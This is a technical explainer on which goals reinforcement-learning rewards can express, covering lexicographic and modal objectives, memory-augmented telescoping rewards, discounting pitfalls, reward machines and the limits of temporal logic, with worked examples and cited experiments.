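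To discourage risk, a designer might want to replace a return with a cautious function of it, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so a memoryless reward can't turn returns into their logarithms. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where arbitrary transformations are possible because only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the past.

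Their last class, modal tasks, depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does, as in "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

For example, a robot might have to wait in one of two rooms, and it should choose one that it could leave. In one building the door of room A locks behind the robot, so waiting in B is better. In another building the door of room B locks instead, so waiting in A is better. But a robot that enters a given room and waits there never tries the door, so it goes through the same states and actions in both buildings. Any ordinary reward therefore gives waiting in A the same return in both buildings, and likewise for B, so it can't rank A below B in one and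 above it in the other.

A designer who knows the locks can reward the robot for entering the right room in each building. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution, because in a large environment the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and reinforcement learning is meant to work in unknown environments. Where possible, it is better to let the robot see the lock and to include the lock in the state.

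### Rewards in order of priority

Some designers want safety to come before everything else, so that no amount of reward makes up for any extra risk of disaster. This preference violates continuity. If A is better than B and C is a disaster, any mixture of A and C that gives C some probability is worse than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

A single reward with a large penalty doesn't reproduce this preference. With a penalty of a million points for a disaster, an agent will still accept a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster to gain one point, since the risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.1 points. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) therefore uses two numbers and compares them in order of priority. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding disaster, and uses expected reward only to break ties. The paper builds on Melvin Hausner's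 1954 result that preferences which satisfy the other three classical axioms but not continuity always have such a "lexicographic" representation, possibly with more than two numbers.

They also prove that, in finite environments with discounting, some deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Constrained objectives like the courier firm's lack this property and may need a policy that chooses at random. However, the proof assumes that every component is discounted, so it doesn't directly cover their own two-number model, where the probability of avoiding disaster isn't discounted.

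Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In practice, two policies also rarely carry exactly the same risk, so under strict priorities the second number would seldom matter unless the designer treated small differences as ties.

Priorities don't help the traveller either. If a, b, c and d are lists of numbers compared by priority, adding the same list to both sides of a comparison still preserves the order. So the good routes again require c to rank above d and d above c, which is impossible.

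### How other formalisms compare

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. The following results come from applying some of its definitions to the four routes on the traveller's map.

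| Formalism | Score of a policy | Possible rankings of the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | 8 of the 24 orders without ties |
| Reward machine | The same sum, with rewards that also depend on the automaton's state | All 24 |
| Temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the run is true | At most two groups, such as good and bad |
| Long-run average | Average reward per step over an endless run | All four tie if the traveller stays at G |
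| Function of the expected return | Any function f applied to the Markov score | All 24 |

In the last row, a designer can give each route a different return and use f to put the returns in the right order, but any two policies with the same expected return must still tie, even if one is random and has a different expected score. Such functions can express some goals that no reward for whole runs can, such as having a certain run occur with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for exceeding that. A reward for whole runs can't express this goal because it would always favour making the run more likely.

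Of the formalisms in the table, reward machines, temporal logic, long-run averages and functions of the expected return can each express some ranking that the other three can't. Moving from Markov rewards to another formalism can therefore lose some rankings as well as gain others. Temporal logic can separate the traveller's good routes from the bad ones, which no Markov reward can do, but it can't put three routes in strict order. The most expressive formalisms allow almost any ranking, but the paper suggests that they are intractable to optimise in general. The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state, and doesn't establish how hard each formalism is to use.

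### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their claim is about which abilities an agent develops. It is easy to confuse with Sutton's hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can represent. The traveller's problem doesn't refute their claim, because an agent rewarded for leg lengths might become very good at reading maps and planning trips and still take the worst route under the modulo-10 score.

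Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that handling several conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence, and that maximising a single number won't necessarily produce it. They add that even if a single reward were enough to create general AI, relying on one would make harmful outcomes much more likely. The mathematical results show that no single reward can express some ways of balancing objectives, but not that an agent needs several rewards to become intelligent.

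People who favour a single reward can answer many of the counterexamples by enlarging the state, as with the traveller's running remainder. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows this by letting the designer base rewards on observations that the agent may not have. In the extreme case, the state is the whole history, and any preferences that meet the four classical conditions then have a Markov reward. But this makes the hypothesis much less informative. With twenty junctions and two roads at each, there are about two million complete and partial histories, and an agent that treats each one as a separate state can't apply what it learns in one to another.

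Economists have studied a more compact version of the same idea. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attaches an updatable summary of the past to each choice. If one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every possible state tomorrow, given the updated summary, then that plan must be at least as good today. Plans can therefore still be evaluated by working backward, while preferences depend on the past through the summary.

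Enlarging the state doesn't restore independence or continuity, so it can't help the taxi company, the courier firm or a designer who puts safety first. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals of this kind. They accept the five-condition theorem and agree that an animal whose priorities change with its circumstances could still have a single reward, because the circumstances can go into the state. But an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit has the same problem as the courier firm. They also argue that completeness fails, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. That is less of a problem for a designer, who must compare candidate policies to choose one to deploy.

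Abel and Ho, writing in September 2026, consider the question still partly open. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. Different rewards can express the same preferences, and some preferences can't be expressed with a given kind of reward. The five conditions describe one way of connecting rewards to preferences, and Abel and Ho suspect that many others remain unexplored. They also ask whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Researchers have usually started from rewards, which are easy to compute with. Starting from preferences avoids the limits of any one kind of reward, but the designer then has to describe the preferences, and a full ranking of policies for 20 states and three actions would have about 3.5 billion entries.

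## Adding memory so that the objective becomes a sum

The traveller at M only needs to know the running remainder to choose the right second leg. Nägele and colleagues extend this repair to any objective that scores a run by a function f of numbers produced along the way, such as leg lengths, speeds or investment gains. Their method adds a memory of those numbers to the state and rewards the agent with the change in f at each step.

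### Paying the change in the score

Let x_t be the number produced at step t, h_t the memory before that step and r_t the payment. The designer supplies a rule u for updating the memory and pays

$$r_t=f(x_0,\dots,x_t)-f(x_0,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad\text{with}\qquad h_{t+1}=u(h_t,x_t)$$

The memory must contain enough information to compute r_t from h_t and x_t alone. Then r_t is a Markov reward on the enlarged state, which consists of the environment's state and the memory.

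To see that the payments add up to the objective, write F_t for the score after t steps. Over a run of T steps the agent receives

$$(F_1-F_0)+(F_2-F_1)+\dots+(F_T-F_{T-1})=F_T-F_0$$

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the final score minus F_0, the score of an empty run. F_0 is usually 0. If it isn't, every run's total shifts by the same constant, which doesn't affect which choices are best.

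The equality holds for each run, so it also holds on average when the environment or the policy is random. This remains true when several histories lead to the same memory, because the probability of a run in the enlarged problem is the sum of the probabilities of the original runs that match it. Any algorithm for ordinary rewards can therefore solve the enlarged problem and keep any guarantees it normally has.

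For the traveller, the reward at each step is the change in the remainder, so the route 7-5 gives rewards of +7 and −5, for a total of 2. Working backward, the agent finds that M is worth 5 with a remainder of 4 and 1 with a remainder of 7. At S it compares 4 + 5 = 9 with 7 + 1 = 8 and correctly takes the 4. If the 4 is changed to a 6, it compares 6 + 1 = 7 with 7 + 1 = 8 and takes the 7, reaching the total of 8 that the backward calculation without memory missed.

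Memory matters even more when the agent can't control how the run begins. Suppose a coin toss picks the first leg. An agent that sees the remainder scores 9 after the 4 and 8 after the 7, for an average of 8.5. An agent that doesn't see it averages 5.5 if it always takes the 5 and 6.5 if it always takes the 1. Choosing at random gives an average between those two, so a memoryless agent can't do better than 6.5.

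Changing the rewards without showing the agent the remainder would not help. Taking the 5 would then give +5 half the time and −5 the other half, averaging 0, while taking the 1 would always give +1. The agent would take the 1 every time and average 6.5.

### Memory for common objectives

The table gives the memory and payment for five objectives that Nägele and colleagues work out, with x for the newest number.

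| Objective | Memory | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Largest number so far, m | max(0, x − m) |
| Minimum | Smallest number so far, m | min(0, x − m) |
| Product | Product so far, m, starting at 1 | xm − m |
| Sharpe ratio within a run | Mean gain, mean squared gain and number of gains | New ratio minus old ratio |
| Highest running total | Distance d of the current total below its highest point | max(0, x − d) |

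For the maximum and minimum, the first step has no earlier value to compare with, so its reward is x. For the product, the rewards add up to the product minus 1, because the score of an empty run is 1.

The memory for the Sharpe ratio is enough because the variance is the mean squared gain minus the square of the mean gain, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. After gains of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, the mean squared gain is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ratio is 2. A third gain of 2 leaves the mean at 2 but lowers the standard deviation to about 0.82. The ratio rises to about 2.45, and the agent receives the increase of about 0.45 as its reward. The ratio is undefined when the standard deviation is zero, as it always is after a single gain, so the designer must choose a value for it, such as 0.

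The agent can always use a list of every number so far as its memory, but that list grows with the run. A memory of constant size exists exactly when f can be computed after every step from a fixed number of values that are updated one step at a time. This can be hard to check, so Nägele and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition, which is that f depends only on the number of steps and a fixed set of running results, each of which combines the steps by one operation, such as adding, multiplying or taking the maximum. The Sharpe ratio meets this condition with two running sums, one of the gains and one of their squares.

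Both conditions depend only on how many values the agent stores, not on how precise those values are. In principle, a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole history, so a designer should also check that ordinary precision is enough.

### Discounting breaks the sum

The rewards add up to f only if they all count equally. Route 4-5 gives rewards of 4 and then 5, while route 7-1 gives 7 and then 1. With a discount factor γ, the returns are 4 + 5γ and 7 + γ. The agent therefore prefers 7-1 whenever γ is below 0.75, even though 7-1 scores 8 and 4-5 scores 9.

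The error has a simple general form. If F_0 is 0, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}(F_{t+1}-F_t)=\gamma^{T-1}F_T+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}F_t$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores after each step, so the agent gets more reward for reaching a high score early, even if the score later drops. In a run of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the final score has only 37% of the weight.

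*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the same problem and suggests either giving the whole score as a reward at the end or adding shaping rewards based on a potential function (a number assigned to each state). Giving the score at the end keeps the ranking if all runs have the same length, because discounting then shrinks every score by the same factor. If lengths vary, it favours short runs. With γ = 0.99, a score of 8 after 5 steps is discounted to about 7.7, and a score of 9 after 20 steps to about 7.4. If every run ends after a limited number of steps, the designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

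Many deep learning algorithms discount anyway because it stabilises training, and this can distort even an ordinary sum of rewards. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, A and B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of −1. From B, the agent can either finish for a reward of −1 or return to A for a reward of γ. Each lap adds −(1 − γ) to the total, so circling forever gives a total of −∞, while going to B and finishing gives −2. But the discounted return from A is −1 for circling and −1 − γ for finishing, so an agent that maximises discounted return circles forever.

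Yin and colleagues stress that this happens however close γ is to 1. This holds in their example because the reward for going back equals γ. If that reward were fixed at 0.9, the agent would finish once γ was above about 0.97. Raising γ can work, but a designer rarely knows the threshold in advance, and they note that values near 1 make training slower and less stable.

### Experiments with exact objectives

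Nägele and colleagues compared agents trained on exact objectives with agents trained on ordinary sums as substitutes. Most agents used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

In one task, the agent landed a simulated spacecraft in random wind and lost points in proportion to its top speed. The agent kept its top speed so far in memory and lost points only when it exceeded that speed. The substitute objective penalised the squared speed at every step, so it also penalised long flights at harmless speeds. The researchers trained five agents for each size of penalty, and those with the exact objective consistently found a better balance between the landing score and top speed.

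The exact objective also helped in investment, but only on the data used for training. The substitute objective was the differential Sharpe ratio, a step-by-step approximation. Agents divided money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. The researchers trained agents on five years of prices, picked the one that did best in the sixth year, and tested it on the seventh. They did this for ten overlapping periods.

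| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact objective | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Selection year | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.18 |
| Test year | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The exact agents were better at what they were trained to do, but they had learned the peculiarities of those years, and a more faithful reward doesn't correct for unrepresentative data.

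The gains were more lasting with quantum circuits. An agent repeatedly rewrites a diagram of a quantum process to make it smaller, and the goal is to find the smallest diagram at any point in the run. The ordinary reward is the reduction in size at each step, which adds up to the total reduction at the end of the run. This penalises the agent for making the diagram bigger, even when it has to do so before it can make it much smaller. An agent trained to maximise the highest running total is not penalised for these temporary increases. On runs of 20 steps, both agents eventually did equally well, but the one with the ordinary reward needed about twice as much training to reach the best performance.

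In related tasks, agents built quantum programs gate by gate. The researchers averaged each agent's improvement over all of training, then divided the average for the exact objective by the average for the ordinary reward. The ratio was between 0.999 and 1.002 when agents searched for new error-correcting codes, so the choice of objective made almost no difference. It ranged from 1.03 to 1.62 across five problems in which agents prepared the states that such codes protect.

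Tests on a small artificial problem suggest why the exact objective can speed up learning. The estimates that guided each update were less noisy and pointed in a somewhat different direction. But on runs of many hundreds of steps, learning started slowly, because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse and so receives zero reward at almost every step under this objective.

### Changing the Bellman equation instead

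Other researchers leave the rewards and the state alone and change how the Bellman equation combines rewards. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sum with a maximum to find the single best molecule in a drug search. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) extends the approach to other rules, including the minimum for network routing. The update for the minimum sets the value of an action to the smaller of its reward and the best value available next, as in the network engineer's backward calculation.

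This approach needs no memory because the value summarises only future rewards. It is valid if nothing is random and the combining rule preserves the ranking of the possible endings. Nägele and colleagues compared it with adding memory under these conditions, on 30 small grids where the agent maximised its smallest reward. Adding memory gave slightly better final results on average, and training was equally fast.

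The changed equation can fail when there is randomness. In their two-step minimum example, the first reward is randomly 1 or −1, and the agent then chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action with reward 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. An agent with memory chooses the risky action after a 1, for an average minimum of 0.7, and the safe action after a −1, for a minimum of −1, so its overall average is −0.15. Cui and Yu's method always chooses the safe action and averages −0.5.

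Most of that difference doesn't come from the missing memory, however. A memoryless agent that always takes the risk averages −0.2, only 0.05 less than the agent with memory. The changed equation misses this policy because it gives the risky action a value of −0.2. It counts the end of the run as a further reward of 0, so the good outcome of 1 also counts as 0. Starting the minimum from infinity would avoid this error, and the method would then find the best memoryless policy, though not the best policy overall.

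*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses infinity as the starting value for the minimum. Its backward calculation can also carry several statistics at once. For a mean, it tracks the count and sum of future rewards, updates both with each earlier reward, and divides the sum by the count only when the mean is needed. The range, variance and Sharpe ratio work similarly.

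Their equation for the best policy requires a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose a run has two gains and its score is their Sharpe ratio. After a first gain of 1, a second gain of 2 gives a ratio of 3 and a second gain of 5 gives 1.5. After a first gain of 6, the same second gains give 2 and 11. The better second gain depends on the first, so the agent cannot choose between them using only a summary of the future.

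Even so, Tang and colleagues report the best result on the same investment task, with a test-year Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92, against 0.48 ± 0.79 for the method with added memory and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximation. The figures come from five random seeds, and the gap between the two newer methods is smaller than either one's standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that Tang and colleagues' method is better.

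When rewards are random, the maximum of the expected rewards is generally not the expected maximum. Suppose each of two steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 8 with equal probability. Both expected rewards are 4, so their maximum is also 4, but the expected maximum is 6 because at least one step gives 8 in three cases out of four. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO agents optimise the maximum of expected rewards, and argue that both quantities can be useful. For the expected maximum, they suggest learning the whole distribution of future results. That would evaluate a fixed policy correctly, but the best choice could still depend on the highest reward so far.

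A new combining rule can also produce unwanted behaviour even when it works as intended. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to maximise the smallest reward it received at any step. The lowest rewards came from the penalty for using its motors, so the robot stopped using them and fell over.

### Reaching goals and avoiding hazards

Safety researchers use similar equations for tasks that combine a goal with a hazard. Let r(s) be positive at the goal and q(s) be positive everywhere outside the hazard. The reach-avoid equation is

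$$V(s)=\min\left\{\max\left\{\max_a V(s'),\;r(s)\right\},\;q(s)\right\}$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. V(s) is positive exactly when the agent can reach the goal without entering the hazard first. The agent needs no memory for this, because it has either succeeded already or still has the whole task ahead of it.

Small changes to the task make memory necessary. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must reach two goals, or reach one goal and avoid hazards forever. If the two goals are at opposite ends of a corridor, a memoryless agent in the middle always turns the same way and never reaches both. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two running records to the state: the best reward so far for each of the two goals, or the best reward and the worst safety margin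 so far when there is one goal and hazards to avoid. They prove that, when transitions are deterministic, remembering more of the past can't improve the result.

They also show that the value at the start can be computed without those records. For two goals, they first solve each goal separately. They then define a new reward that is high in states where the agent is at one goal and can still reach the other, and solve the problem of reaching such a state. To carry out the plan, the agent still has to remember which goal it has already visited.

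When transitions are random, a positive value no longer guarantees safety. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety equation that takes the worst case over an opponent's disturbances but averages over random outcomes. Apart from a discounting term, it gives a state the smaller of its own safety margin and the expected value of the next state. Suppose the margin is 1 now, and the next state is equally likely to be permanently safe with a margin of 5 or permanently unsafe with a margin of −1. The expected next value is 2, so the current state gets a value of 1 for any discount factor, even though half of all runs from it end in failure.

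| Method | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and payments (Nägele and colleagues) | Exact for any f | Exact for the expected value of f |
| Changed equation (Cui and Yu) | Finds the optimum if the rule preserves order | Can choose wrongly |
| Several statistics (Tang and colleagues) | Finds the optimum if one policy is best from every state | Can compute a different objective, and may still need memory |
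| Reach-avoid equation | Exact for reaching a goal before any hazard | A positive value doesn't guarantee safety if the equation averages over chance |

### Finding the smallest memory

Nägele and colleagues worked out the memory for each of their objectives by hand. An extension of the flip test shows how small the memory can be. Take two beginnings, h and h′, that lead to the same state. They can share a memory state if the gap between any two endings e and e′ is the same after both:

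$$J(h,e)-J(h,e')=J(h',e)-J(h',e')$$

Every ending then has the same rank after both beginnings, and a worse choice costs the same number of points.

To turn the merged memory into rewards, the designer picks a reference ending for each enlarged state and computes the score the run would get if it finished that way. The reward for each step is the change in this score. This change is always the difference in score between two endings of the same beginning, so it is the same for all beginnings that share the memory. No smaller memory can give exact scores. If a memory doesn't distinguish two beginnings, any given ending earns the same reward after either of them, so the difference in score between any two endings must also be the same after both.

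At M, this means the traveller only needs to remember whether the remainder is from 5 to 8. If it is, the 5 scores 6 points less than the 1; otherwise, it scores 4 points more. Two memory states are therefore enough, even if the first leg could have any length. With the 1 as the reference ending, the reward is 5 for the 4 and 8 for the 7. At M, the reward for the 1 is 0, while the reward for the 5 is +4 after the 4 and −6 after the 7. The four totals are still 9, 8, 5 and 2. If a later leg could have any length, though, the traveller would need a separate memory state for each of the ten remainders.

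When the objective is already a sum, the gaps are the same after every beginning, so no memory is needed. *AETDICE* (2026), which uses telescoping rewards for functions of several accumulated rewards, similarly finds that if the function is linear, the telescoping reward does not depend on what the agent has accumulated.

If nothing is random and the designer only wants the best run, a coarser rule is enough. Two beginnings can be merged whenever the endings rank in the same order after both, even if the gaps between scores differ. The longest-leg score then needs no memory. If the endings are random, the size of the gaps matters again, and the agent has to remember the longest leg so far.

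### What memory costs

Memory multiplies the number of states. A map with 1,000 junctions and ten possible remainders at each has 10,000 states, and an agent that learns about every state separately needs correspondingly more experience. A neural network can share what it learns between similar memories, which helps when nearby values have similar best actions. This is less helpful for remainders, because nearby ones can have different best actions, as at M, where the best leg for a remainder of 8 differs from the best leg for 9.

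For some objectives, such as the median reward, the memory has to keep growing. The rewards 1, 5, 9 and the rewards 2, 5, 8 both have a median of 5. Two further rewards of 0 lower the medians to 1 and 2, while two further rewards of 100 raise them to 9 and 8. The difference between these endings is 8 after the first beginning and 6 after the second, so the agent has to distinguish the two beginnings. In longer runs, different endings can make almost any past reward the median, so the agent must remember nearly all of them. If rewards come from a five-point scale, five counters are enough, but the counts still grow. Tang and colleagues exclude the median from their method for the same reason and mention approximate running summaries as a possible solution.

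Memory can also create a need for equipment after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose memory holds past rewards must keep receiving them once deployed, even if it has stopped learning. This is easy to arrange in a video game, but a robot that learned with motion sensors and thermal cameras in a laboratory may not have them where it is deployed.

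They list fully deterministic environments among the exceptions where the finished policy may not need the memory. On the traveller's map, for example, the best route, 4-5, is easy to follow without knowing the remainder, though the learning algorithm may still need the remainder to find it. The exception does not apply if the agent has to pass through the same state more than once and act differently each time, as in the corridor with two goals.

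When the real rewards won't be available, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict them and having the agent learn with the predictions from the start. In their example, an agent has two objectives and its score is the lower of their totals. One option first gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then lets the agent choose which objective gets another 4. An agent that sees the first reward always scores 4. A model can only predict the average, (2, 2), so an agent that relies on it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. Another option always gives (3, 3). An agent trained with real rewards would reject it, but one trained with the predictions would learn to take it and score 3.

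## Writing history-dependent rewards as automata

The traveller's memory, a running remainder, is easy to work out by hand. The memory an agent needs for a task with several stages, deadlines and prohibitions is much harder to work out. A designer can instead describe the desired behaviour in a formal language and have a program construct the memory.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove took this approach in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone has asked for it. They define a decision process with non-Markovian reward, which has the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process but a reward function that depends on the whole history. The designer writes formulas and assigns each a reward, which the agent receives at every step where the formula is true of the history so far. The formulas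 are written in a temporal logic of the past, which adds operators such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since" to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

Small differences between formulas can change what the agent should do. If G means that there is coffee on the desk, the formula G rewards the agent at every step while the coffee is there, so the agent may do best to stay and guard it. The formula "G now, and never before" rewards it only once. To reward the first delivery after a request, the designer can write "G now, and a request was outstanding one step ago", where "outstanding" means that there has been no G since the request.

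The program determines what to remember by working out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now. The formula "a request is outstanding" is true if someone makes a request now, whatever happened before. It is false if coffee arrives and nobody makes a new request. Otherwise, it has the same value as one step earlier. The agent therefore only has to remember whether a request is outstanding. With that record added to the state, the reward is Markov and standard planning methods apply.

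### Reward machines

The coffee agent's record works like a machine with two states that switches when a request or a delivery happens. In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed writing the reward as such a machine in the first place, and called it a reward machine. In the definition that Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use, it has six parts:

$$\langle\, U,\; u_0,\; F,\; P,\; \delta_u,\; \delta_r \,\rangle$$

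U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the state the machine starts in, and F contains the states in which it stops. P is a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot has just passed the switch". A separate labelling function L gives the propositions that are true in each environment state. After every step, a machine in state u reads the label ℓ of the new environment state, outputs the reward δ_r(u, ℓ) and moves to state δ_u(u, ℓ).

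Here each transition gives a numeric reward. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) also gives the more general form, in which each machine state selects a Markov reward function.

The robot that must pass its switch an even number of times needs a machine with two states:

| Machine state | Robot passes the switch | Robot doesn't pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Move to Odd, pay −1 | Stay, pay 0 |
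| Odd | Move to Even, pay +1 | Stay, pay 0 |

Every run with an even number of visits receives a total reward of 0, and every run with an odd number receives −1. Each reward is the change in a score that is 1 for an even count and 0 for an odd one, so the rewards telescope as in the previous section. The designer could also give no reward until the run ends, and then give 1 if the machine is in Even. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that with a single reward of this kind, the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of success.

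For remainders modulo 10, the machine has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and starts in 0. When it reads a leg of length k, it follows the rule

$$\delta_u(u,k)=(u+k)\bmod 10,\qquad \delta_r(u,k)=\delta_u(u,k)-u$$

The rewards are again the changes in the running remainder. By the smallest-memory criterion, two memory states would be enough for the traveller's map, but the ten-state machine handles trips with any number of legs. Here the labelling function has to take the action as input as well as the new location, because both legs out of S lead to M. Many versions of the definition allow this.

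### Q-learning on the combined states

To use the machine, the agent learns on pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Together these pairs form the product of the environment and the machine. Its transition probabilities are

$$\Pr\left((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\right)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta_u(u,L(s'))\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the reward is δ_r(u, L(s′)). Neither depends on anything before the current pair, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use this construction to prove that Q-learning with their kind of machine converges to an optimal policy. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning: rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

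Treating the product as just another environment wastes information, because the agent knows the machine's rules. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a method that takes advantage of them, called counterfactual experiences. After each real step from s to s′, the agent works out what the machine would have paid, and where it would have moved, from every one of its states. It then makes one update for each machine state u:

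$$Q_u(s,a)\leftarrow Q_u(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r_u+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{u'}(s',a')-Q_u(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, r_u is the reward from u and u′ is the next machine state. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that these invented experiences are valid because the machine's state does not affect how the environment changes, so the same step would have been just as likely in any other machine state.

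If the traveller's first leg could leave any remainder, there would be twenty values to learn at M, one for each combination of remainder and second leg. Ordinary Q-learning would need at least twenty trips to try them all. With counterfactual experiences, two trips are enough, one by each second leg, because a trip by the 5 shows that the reward is +5 after remainders 0 to 4 and −5 after remainders 5 to 9. The agent needs less experience but not less computation, since it makes ten updates per step. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose. Q-learning can do this, but PPO learns from its current policy's own behaviour, so it can't use these experiences directly.

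### Why temporal logic can't count visits in pairs

Many designers prefer writing a formula to drawing an automaton. A common choice is linear temporal logic on finite runs, which describes the future of a run with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Adalat and colleagues give the example "eventually an intruder breaks in, and there is never a collision". A program translates the formula into an automaton that checks whether a run satisfies it. In the worst case, this translation takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, but Adalat and colleagues note that practical formulas are usually simple and existing tools often translate them in milliseconds.

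However, no formula in this logic means "the robot passes the switch an even number of times". To see why, consider runs in which the robot passes the switch at every step, so that they differ only in length. A formula with k temporal operators has the same truth value on all such runs longer than k steps:

- A formula without temporal operators depends only on the first step, which is the same in every run.
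- "Next A" is true when A is true one step later. If A has a fixed truth value on all runs longer than some length, "next A" has one on all runs at least one step longer than that.
- "A until B" is true if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A until B" is true one step later. Once A and B have fixed truth values, making the run longer doesn't change the result.

"Eventually" and "always" can be written with "until", so they add no expressive power. But the parity of the visits changes with every extra step, however long the run. The same argument, applied backward from the end of the run, shows that the past-looking logic of Bacchus and colleagues can't express an even count either.

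The exact limit is a classical result. The logic defines the star-free languages, which are the sets of runs that one can describe with union, concatenation and complement, but without the star, the operator that means "repeat any number of times". Regular expressions do have the star. With v for a step that includes a visit and n for a step that doesn't, an even number of visits is

$$(n^{*}\,v\,n^{*}\,v)^{*}\,n^{*}$$

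With ten v's inside the brackets instead of two, the expression would require the number of v's to be a multiple of ten. Linear dynamic logic, which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators, can also express this requirement. Linear dynamic logic and regular expressions both describe exactly the sets of finite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. Li and colleagues note that reward machines cover both regular expressions and temporal logic on finite runs.

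So a tool that accepts only temporal logic cannot produce the two-state machine above from visits alone. The designer can get around this in two ways. If the robot can make at most five visits, a formula can list 0, 2 and 4 visits separately, but it gets longer as the limit rises. Or, if the switch controls a lamp, the lamp's state records whether the number of visits is even or odd, so the designer can add the proposition "the lamp is on" and require it to have its original value at the end.

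### Counting without a limit

A finite machine can count modulo 10 over a run of any length, but it can't compare two counts that have no upper limit. Suppose an agent must do A any number of times and then do B the same number of times. A machine with 100 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of A's between 0 and 100. Any sequence of B's then leads to the same result after both runs, so the machine must either reject the right number of B's after one run or accept a wrong number after the other.

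*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) discusses three extensions that can handle the task. Counting reward automata add counters, which go up with each A and down with each B. With two or more counters, they can carry out any computation. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first, so they also suit a robot that must retrace its turns in reverse order. The third extension, the paper's own, uses the Runtime Monitoring Language, which was designed for checking running software and can store values in variables and compare them with if-else rules.

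They tested their machines on a grid where the agent reads a number N, then has to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. Agents with the new machines learned the task for every N they tried, up to 10. Agents with counting automata failed for N above 3, but only because the researchers hadn't defined larger inputs for those automata. For N up to 3, counting automata with counterfactual experiences learned fastest, followed by the new machines and then by counting automata without counterfactual experiences. With N limited to 10, an ordinary reward machine with 33 states could give the same rewards, so the experiment doesn't show a need for unlimited memory, but with the new machines the designer doesn't have to write those states out. In another example, the agent's next destination depends on whether it has seen A at least M times. An ordinary machine or a counting automaton needs M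 separate branches for this, while the new language needs a fixed number.

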